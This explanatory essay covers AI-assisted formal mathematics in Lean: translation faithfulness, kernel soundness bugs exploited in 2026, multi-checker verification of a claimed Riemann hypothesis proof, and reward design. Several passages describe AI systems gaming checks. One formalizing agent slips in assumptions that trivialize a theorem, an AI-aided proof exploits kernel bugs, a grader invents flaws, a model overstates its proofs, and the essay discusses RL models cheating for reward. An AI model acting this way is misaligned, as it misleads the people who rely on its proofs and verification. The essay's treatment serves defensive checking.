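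Research papers are harder to translate because they often leave assumptions unstated or introduce them pages earlier. In *FormalTCS* (2026), which covers theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization. Every project compiled without `sorry`, and experts judged 473 of the 494 translated items faithful (95.7%). The 21 errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst paper, a quarter of the items were wrong.

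In their system, one agent translates each statement, another compares the translation with the paper, and a third repairs it. Later, if repeated attempts at a proof fail, the system may add an assumption that seems to be missing. Sometimes the paper made this assumption elsewhere. In other cases, the added assumption was a key fact that the system was supposed to prove, which made the theorem easier to prove and less useful.

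Two other findings from 2026 are less encouraging. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* estimates that only about 43% of 314 proved statements captured the problem they came from. Many of the rest were true but irrelevant, and some just equated a number with itself. The estimate is rough because it rests on 45 examples checked by one person. Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. It claimed to have formalized 56% of the statements in one of the books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on AI to check that the translations were faithful.

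These studies use different texts and standards, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They do suggest that error rates have fallen quickly for textbook statements, and that for any model, the fact that a translation compiles is weak evidence that it preserves the original meaning.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

One common check is back-translation. On Prove2Me, an agent that has not seen the original text reads the Lean statement and its definitions and explains them in ordinary mathematics. A person then compares this explanation with the original. In one example, related to an Erdős problem, the agent's version made explicit that the statement allowed n to be 0 and that two sets in it did not have to be related, both of which a reader could easily have missed in the code.

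Back-translation lets people who don't read Lean check a formal statement, but it can itself be wrong. An agent that guesses what the author meant could hide the error it is supposed to reveal. Deciding which differences from the original matter also takes judgment. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) accepts a formal statement stronger than the textbook's, since the textbook result follows from it, but rejects one that does not imply the original.

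Lean can help test a translation by proving its consequences. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest prime above 10, but the translation only asks for a prime above 10. Lean will then accept proofs for both 11 and 13, although only 11 answers the original problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this method to flag 225 statements. Two AI judges agreed that 187 of these were unfaithful and that 17 were faithful. When the researchers pointed out that Lean had accepted two answers, both judges changed their minds about all 17. The question was leading, but if a problem has a single answer, a statement that allows two is wrong regardless of the judges' verdict.

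A related test is to translate a statement several times and try to prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and Lean confirmed that 113 pairs were equivalent. The search found no proof for the other 70, but those may still be equivalent. Translations that are proved equivalent can still share a mistake.

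AI judges are cheap enough to use on every statement. On a random sample, the two judges used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. But as translators improve, a larger share of the judges' rejections will be mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are bad, just 8% of its rejections are correct.

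False alarms may be tolerable because the translator only has to try again, but missed errors are worse because they stay in the finished work. *Fyan* (2026), a system whose AI judge must list every difference between text and code, still missed 46 mismatches in a test on 300 statements. The judge detected a difference each time but treated it as a harmless change of notation.

*M2F* (2026) relies on human review as the only final check, because AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the statements. But human reviewers also disagree with each other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three reviewers gave the same translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. It says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero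 matrix is a counterexample.

Human review is most practical when authors check their own theorems. Taylor, who has been formalizing his papers with AI since February 2026, says about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check confidently that the results were right. He already knew what each theorem should state, and Mathlib covers much of the mathematics behind his papers. Someone checking the classification of finite simple groups would have to understand thousands of lines of new definitions and know the sporadic groups well enough to notice if one was defined incorrectly.

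## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Even when a formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim, a proof that Lean accepts establishes that claim only if Lean is sound, meaning that it accepts no proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a single accepted proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, would make every statement and its negation provable.

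### What a user has to trust

Someone who relies on a theorem checked in Lean trusts its formal statement, Lean's logic, the kernel that implements the logic, the compiler that builds the kernel, and the computer that runs it.

Worries about the logic go back to 1901, when Bertrand Russell showed that an early form of set theory contradicted itself by allowing the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lean uses type theory, in which such a definition is a grammatical error. Hales points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory behind Lean, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms for some extremely large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory.

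The kernel can contain bugs, and so can the compiler and the runtime, the code that handles memory, text and large numbers while a program runs. Lean 4.33.1 marked a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, although the kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a runtime function for cutting up text, which the security company examined while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Version 4.34 fixed the problem and also requires a recent copy of the library Lean uses for large numbers, because older copies contain arithmetic bugs that could affect proofs.

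### Buzzard's four questions

OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written results in October 2026 led Buzzard to write down what a reader should ask before believing that Lean code proves a theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes his questions roughly as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
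3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The second question can be hard to answer. Buzzard writes on Xena that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the work until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

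Lean lets a project change notation and definitions, so a file can appear to prove one statement while proving another. A project can also assume what it was supposed to prove by declaring it an axiom.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. For honest proofs, the check marks in Lean's editor are enough. The guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, whatever the intentions of the people who generated them.

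### Bugs found in 2026

For years, people found very few bugs that threatened Lean's soundness. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The same happened with other proof assistants, and an AI model helped find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI help, that contained no `sorry` and passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug in it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour later.

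The "disproof" had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

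The table combines this case with the others described in Lean's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2* and *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). Lean4lean is a third checker, partly copied from the official kernel.

| Location of the bug | Found by | Fix released | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | July 22 | None if users followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs |
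| Kernel (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | July 28 | Lean4lean had the same bug, and old versions of nanoda had a different one |
| Kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with its internal models | September 14 | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Kernel | Selsam, in the same way | September 14 | Nanoda accepted the false proof, and lean4lean probably did not have the bug |
| Runtime | Selsam, in the same way | September 14 | None for checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

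All five bugs required purpose-built input, so they cast little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith. They matter for proofs from a source with a reason to cheat, which might include a model that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of two people betting on whether this will happen argues that it will, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately looked for all the bugs it found.

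NanoProof's search found false proofs without being told to look for them, although the gap that let them through was outside the kernel and much easier to hit. It therefore seems sensible to check AI-written proofs as if they were designed to fool the checker, especially since the extra checks take little work compared with finding the proof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, blames the Collatz bug on Lean's design, arguing that Lean's kernel contains too much. The bug was in code that handles certain definitions of new data types. In Isabelle and HOL Light, code outside the kernel builds such definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

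He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several more kernel bugs that Selsam had found, and nanoda had caught all of them. So second checkers do help, although some of the bugs in the table show that two checkers can fail together. Paulson's argument for smaller kernels is harder to rebut, and Lean's developers are now simplifying Lean's kernel.

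### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

A Lean project can run its own code while it compiles, and that code could interfere with the check. The first defence is to export the finished proof to a file that lists its definitions, statements and proof terms. A checker can read this file without running any of the project's code.

A tool called comparator deals with Buzzard's third question. It takes a challenge file, which contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of a proof and imports only trusted libraries such as Mathlib. It confirms that the project proves this statement with the same definitions and only permitted axioms, then has one or more kernels check the proof. Comparator alone could not stop the Collatz "disproof", because the statement was correct and the bug was in the kernel.

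For that reason, people also run several independently written checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena now lists 36. Since October, Lean users have been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others by running one command (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Two of the four, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs of their own correctness. Breitner began working towards them on July 30, first with a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but this was too slow for practical use. Con-leche instead has one proof that covers everything it could accept. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's supervision.

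The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Every type corresponds to a set, and every term of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Con-leche therefore cannot accept one. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

A correct algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the compiler or runtime contains a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers and runtimes, so both programs are unlikely to accept the same false proof.

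The official kernel checked con-leche's proof of correctness, which is somewhat circular. A kernel bug could in principle have let through a mistake in that proof, but only if the proof triggered the bug. Other checkers can also examine the proof.

### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Con-leche's proof of correctness assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem states that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it covers basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

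The argument uses a sentence G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. It would then be inconsistent, so a consistent system has no proof of G. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G by modus ponens, which a consistent system cannot do.

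If Lean could prove, without extra assumptions, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, it would have proved its own consistency, because con-leche checks Lean's own logic. Lean would therefore be inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove that the set theory is consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory.

This is a weak reason to doubt any particular theorem. Most of modern mathematics rests on set theory, and mathematicians have found no contradiction in its standard axioms in about a century. Lean's logic needs somewhat more than those axioms because translating it into set theory requires very large sets, but set theorists have also long studied these.

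### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. These zeros are the inputs for which the function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, they all lie on the line of complex numbers with real part ½, except for the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

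On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that give information about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Alpöge's four-page announcement describes weeks of work in which he steered Claude towards a promising analogy. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting zeros with multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how a substitute might work in a simple case, and Claude found how to extend it. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

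RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x exceed their expected size by at most slightly more than √x throughout very long ranges. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would contradict this bound. The third uses the fact that the nontrivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line where the real part is ½, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

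Alpöge admits that he had not mastered much of the mathematics when he released the proof. Claude also wrote a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge withheld as unreadable "slop". He noted that its first theorem includes an explanation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

Mathlib already contained the statement as a two-line definition. It is the claim that a complex number s has real part ½ whenever the zeta function is zero at s, s is not one of the trivial zeros, and s is not 1, where the function has no ordinary value. The trivial zeros appear in the definition as −2(n + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

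Andrew Sutherland of MIT spent the day of the release checking the code with the help of Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the project's copy of Mathlib with the official one | Identical, byte for byte |
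| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them after he raised a time limit |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted in just over three minutes |
| Con-leche's own version of comparator | All five theorems match the intended statements |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. The full comparator run and the official kernel's check of the exported file were still in progress.

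The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and answered Buzzard's questions in order. The proof uses Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers had accepted the exported file, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others written by third parties in different programming languages.

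Claude found the proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run his checks. But people wrote the official kernel and nanoda long before that, and many others repeated the compilation, so the result does not depend on trusting Claude. Few long proofs in mathematics have had stronger support, because for this one to be wrong, either several very different programs would have to accept the same false proof, or reviewers would have to have missed an error in a very short statement about a well-studied function.

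Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempt at the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

### Certainty without understanding

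The certification establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true but does not explain why. The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes proving a result from explaining it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where he ranks three new results by how "digested" they are. All three came from work with AI and have Lean proofs, and Alpöge had a part in each.

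Of the three proofs, the most fully digested shows that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. It has a human-readable paper. The proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force comes next. Its paper is technically readable and its strategy is broadly clear, but Tao thinks it still needs to be written up properly. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis comes last because it exists only in Lean. Tao expects it to take some time to digest, though he notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help.

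Some mathematicians are uneasy about accepting such a result at all. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes theorems checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians come to know something by trying to doubt it. His example, borrowed from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one, an experience that a Lean certificate doesn't give its reader.

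Readers can repeat a machine check, however, which makes it more like an experiment than an expert's word. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it in minutes. A person who distrusts every existing checker can write another. Most mathematicians will not repeat the check and will rely on the people who did, just as they already rely on others for long published proofs such as the original classification of finite simple groups, which few people have ever read in full. Friedman is still right that none of this gives a mathematician personal insight into why the theorem is true.

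In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and propose that an argument should count as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the Lean code is not yet a proof. But calling the triumph empty understates the value of certainty. Many published theorems assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption. For example, Gary Miller's fast 1976 test for prime numbers relied on the hypothesis to guarantee its answers, which are now guaranteed even though nobody fully understands the proof.

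Mathematicians can also study the code. The atlas project divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean source. It also extracted the part that derives the hypothesis from the difficult estimate about primes, and had Lean check that part separately with the estimate as an assumption. A reader can therefore learn how the hypothesis follows from the estimate without first understanding the estimate's proof. Alpöge expects others to simplify the whole proof greatly, and intends to write it up properly himself.

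## Whether strong AI needs a proof system

Without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to believe 17 million lines of code about the Riemann hypothesis. This shows only that people needed a checker to trust the result. AI might still become good at reasoning without one. People who call proof systems "central" to AI can also mean different things.

### Four meanings of "central"

A proof system could play any of these roles:

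- **Reward:** during training, the model learns from what the checker accepts.
- **Tool:** the model uses the proof system while it works on a problem.
- **Final check:** the proof system accepts or rejects the finished answer.
- **Decision-maker:** the AI system does whatever it can deduce that it should do.

One way to test each role is to imagine taking the proof system away. For AlphaGeometry, that means its deduction engine, and for the others it means Lean:

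| Role removed | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | It used no rewards, but would lose all its training examples | Reinforcement learning stops | Other graders can replace it |
| Tool | It can suggest points but prove nothing | It cannot see what a tactic does | It can still write proofs in prose, but very little valid Lean |
| Final check | It has no other check | Nothing certifies its proofs | People or AI graders have to read the proofs |
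| Decision-maker | The engine makes the deductions, but the model chooses the points | Little changes, because the network and search choose the tactics | Nothing changes |

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof cannot work without their proof systems, because their designers built them that way. A general language model loses much less.

None of the three relies on a proof system to decide what to do, although early AI researchers hoped for something similar. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that Ju and Dong say is widely considered the first true AI program, proved theorems in symbolic logic. In 1959 John McCarthy proposed a program that would choose its actions by deducing them from stated facts. Since today's leading systems don't work this way, the open questions are about the role of proof systems in rewards, tools and final checks.

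### The argument from reliable reward

The most ambitious case for proof systems is about training. It has three premises:

1. To learn to reason well, a model needs a reward that it cannot earn by reasoning badly.
2. For long arguments, only formal checking provides such a reward.
3. Skill that a model gains this way carries over to other tasks.

If all three are true, developers who want strong general AI will have to train it with a proof system.

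The usual alternative is to reward a model when its final answer is correct. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that many theorems have no final answer to compare. For example, suppose managers and engineers have access to a building. A model might conclude that Alex has no access because he isn't a manager, which doesn't follow, since he could be an engineer. If Alex does lack access, rewarding the correct answer would reinforce the faulty step.

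An unreliable grader does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the grader accepts all of those but also 5% of the flawed ones. In 1,000 attempts, it rewards 10 correct proofs and about 50 flawed ones, so the model is mostly trained to repeat mistakes. Lean makes far fewer errors, although a model could still learn to exploit a bug.

But a reliable reward helps only if the model sometimes receives it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this on logic problems written in ordinary language. The model had to follow its reasoning with a complete Lean proof. Only 13.8% of its proofs passed on one set of hard problems and 4.4% on another. Those that passed were typically a single automatic tactic, which revealed little about the model's reasoning. The model was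 also less accurate than one rewarded only for final answers. AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by first learning to write Lean from human proofs and then practising on problems of varied difficulty.

### Training a model to grade prose

The claim that only formal checking can reward long arguments has some support, because small errors add up. Suppose each step of a proof has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that the grader misses. A 20-step proof then has a 2% chance of containing one, but a 1,000-step proof has a 63% chance.

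Expert readers miss mistakes too. Ju and Dong give the example of the Busemann–Petty problem, the question of whether a symmetric convex body must have a smaller volume than another if every slice through its centre is smaller. In 1994 the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, published a proof that the answer is no in four or more dimensions. A 1999 paper showed that the answer is yes in four dimensions.

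DeepSeekMath-V2 is the clearest evidence against the claim that strong AI needs a proof system. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs written in prose, and used the grades as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one that was fundamentally flawed. The grader received more reward the closer its score was to the human one.

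The grader could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. When they added this check to the grader's reward, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed just as accurate. The third model produced those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence that the reports improved.

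The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. If the written self-assessment is otherwise sound, the rewards work out like this:

| Proof's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
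| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits its proof is wrong therefore earns more than one that bluffs.

As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find mistakes in them. DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times and the third model confirm any flaws the grader reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human scoring.

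On hard problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, cautions that a trained model's verdict on a proof is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check. This matters to anyone relying on a particular theorem, but a training reward can be less certain, as long as it favours good proofs often enough for the model to improve. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a trained grader can meet that standard for competition problems. It is much weaker evidence that a grader could do so for hundred-page research papers, where expert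 scores are expensive and experts miss errors.

### Whether formal training carries over

The third premise is hard to test because training data for general models usually mixes many subjects. The most direct evidence comes from small models and logic puzzles.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on problems stated in both ordinary language and formal logic. For each step, a model has to list the facts it uses, the logical rule it applies and its conclusion. An SMT solver checks whether the conclusion follows from those facts. Later steps can use a conclusion only if it passed this check. Every valid step earns some reward, but only steps that the answer depends on share in the reward for a correct answer.

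They then tested a trained model on two other logic benchmarks. On ProofWriter, its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9%, and the share of steps that passed the solver's check rose from 77.1% to 97.6%. On FOLIO, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 90.9%, which could be chance, but the share of valid steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6%. Some FOLIO problems need rules for "for all" and "there exists" that the training did not cover, so the model had learned something broader than the rules it practised.

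Checking individual steps helped the weaker model more. On the hard problems from the training benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9% with the full method and 37.9% without the step checks. The stronger Qwen3-8B scored 92.6% with the full method and 90.3% without the step checks. *VeriLogic* (2026), which uses Lean as the checker, also reports better accuracy for three models on six logic benchmarks.

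All these tests are still logic puzzles. They show that formal checking can improve deduction in ordinary language, but not that it makes a model better at planning, science or everyday judgment.

Heavy formal training can also damage other skills. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, studied Goedel-Prover-V2. Its developers trained the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then on Lean problems alone. The original model scored 89.4% on a standard test of calling outside software correctly. After the formal training, its score was close to zero.

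Chung and colleagues restored most of this ability with 100 examples of the model searching Mathlib while writing a proof. The score on the general test rose to 83.8%, although none of the examples involved the software in that test. So the formal training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The recovery was a kind of transfer from Lean, but the model was mostly regaining a skill it had learned before it specialized.

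There is better evidence for transfer from general ability to theorem proving than for the reverse. In the AlphaProof Nexus experiments, a general model in a simple loop with Lean proved nine open Erdős problems, while AlphaProof's search alone proved none.

### Olympiad gold in prose

At the 2025 IMO, AI systems that wrote proofs in prose beat those that wrote formal proofs. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had noted that language models struggled with proofs because their training relied on problems with short answers, while AlphaProof produced rigorous proofs by design. The best general models had solved two of six problems at a similar US contest that year.

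OpenAI and Google then each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects the companies' statements. OpenAI's experimental model read the official problems and wrote proofs in prose over two 4.5-hour sessions, without Lean, other tools or the internet. Three former IMO medalists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Google's entry, a version of Gemini Deep Think, also wrote in prose within the contest's time limits, and official IMO graders graded its proofs.

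ByteDance Seed (2025) entered Seed-Prover, which works in Lean and uses a separate engine for geometry:

| System | Proofs | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | Contest limits | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think | Prose | Contest limits | 35 |
| Seed-Prover | Lean and a geometry engine | Three days | 30 |

People also translated the problems for Seed-Prover by hand. It solved Problem 1 after the contest, taking four more days and 4,000 lines of Lean. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the start-up Harmonic also posted formal proofs of five problems. So the formal systems could also solve five problems, but Seed-Prover needed much longer.

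These scores are weaker evidence of ability in the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025. OpenAI, Google and ByteDance all failed to solve that problem. The mathematician Terence Tao also warned against comparing results when companies choose their own test conditions and can leave failures unreported.

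The 2025 results show that an AI system can reach this level without a proof system as a tool or a final check. Whether the companies used one in training is less clear. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the work went beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", and his colleague Noam Brown said OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was focusing on ordinary language. Google said it had used theorem-proving data in reinforcement learning, and that data might include formal proofs.

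A year later, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The systems were Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the organizers graded the solutions. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three versions of a language model, which suggests that the task no longer needed a company's largest model. Neither article mentions a proof assistant, but either company may have used one in training.

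Formal systems solved the 2026 problems too. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes a problem in ordinary language, finds an answer, translates it into Lean and proves it. One AI judge compares the translation with the original problem. If an attempt fails, another judge decides whether the program needs a new mathematical idea or just has to repair its Lean code. With K2-Horizon-7B, an open model of 7 billion parameters, the program solved all six problems without extra training.

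By 2026, both methods could produce complete solutions at this level, so Olympiad scores are no longer much evidence that strong mathematical reasoning requires formal proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release offers similar evidence from research mathematics. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, writes that most of the results came from a single prompt. In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Friedman notes that OpenAI said its models worked on each result for an average of three hours.

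About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, and roughly 400 did not. If the prose proofs in those 400 are mostly right, a model can do a great deal of new mathematics without a formal proof of each result. But the model may have learned from formal proofs in training, and the code OpenAI published does not show whether the model used Lean to find any of the arguments.

OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean made the difference. If Lean had no effect on errors, three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. The three papers also had the same kind of mistake, so they may not count as separate failures.

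Only three of about 400 papers had been withdrawn, but the true error rate could be much higher because people had not checked all the papers carefully. Buzzard wrote in November that even for the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests.

### Neuro-symbolic design and the bitter lesson

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks recognize patterns well but are unreliable at exact, multi-step reasoning, and that AI should combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. In 2024 he cited AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof in support of this approach, known as neuro-symbolic AI.

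AlphaGeometry fits his case well, because its engine and network together solved far more problems than the engine alone, and a bad suggestion from the network could not make a proof invalid.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but that general methods work better in the end because they can use more computation. He named two such methods, search and learning. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human ideas about strategy.

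Google's own results follow Sutton's pattern. In 2024 it needed AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry2 and days of computation to score 28 points, and a year later a general language model scored 35 within the contest's time limits. A special engine also seems less necessary for geometry than before. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), a post to other Lean users, describes how Axiom Math's prover solved a problem about the centre of a triangle's circumscribed circle in Lean. The company concludes that a geometry engine is "Not A Must-Have".

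Other evidence is mixed. HAGeo, which uses a hand-written rule and no neural network, solved more olympiad problems than AlphaGeometry, so human knowledge of geometry was still valuable in 2025. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic but no advice on finding proofs, so it is not really the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. It can check millions of attempts automatically, which search and learning need.

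The dispute also depends on how broadly people use "neuro-symbolic". Marcus has counted language models that write and run code as examples. By that definition, most AI agents already qualify, including every model that uses Lean. But then the claim is mainly that models benefit from software tools, which few of Sutton's followers would deny.

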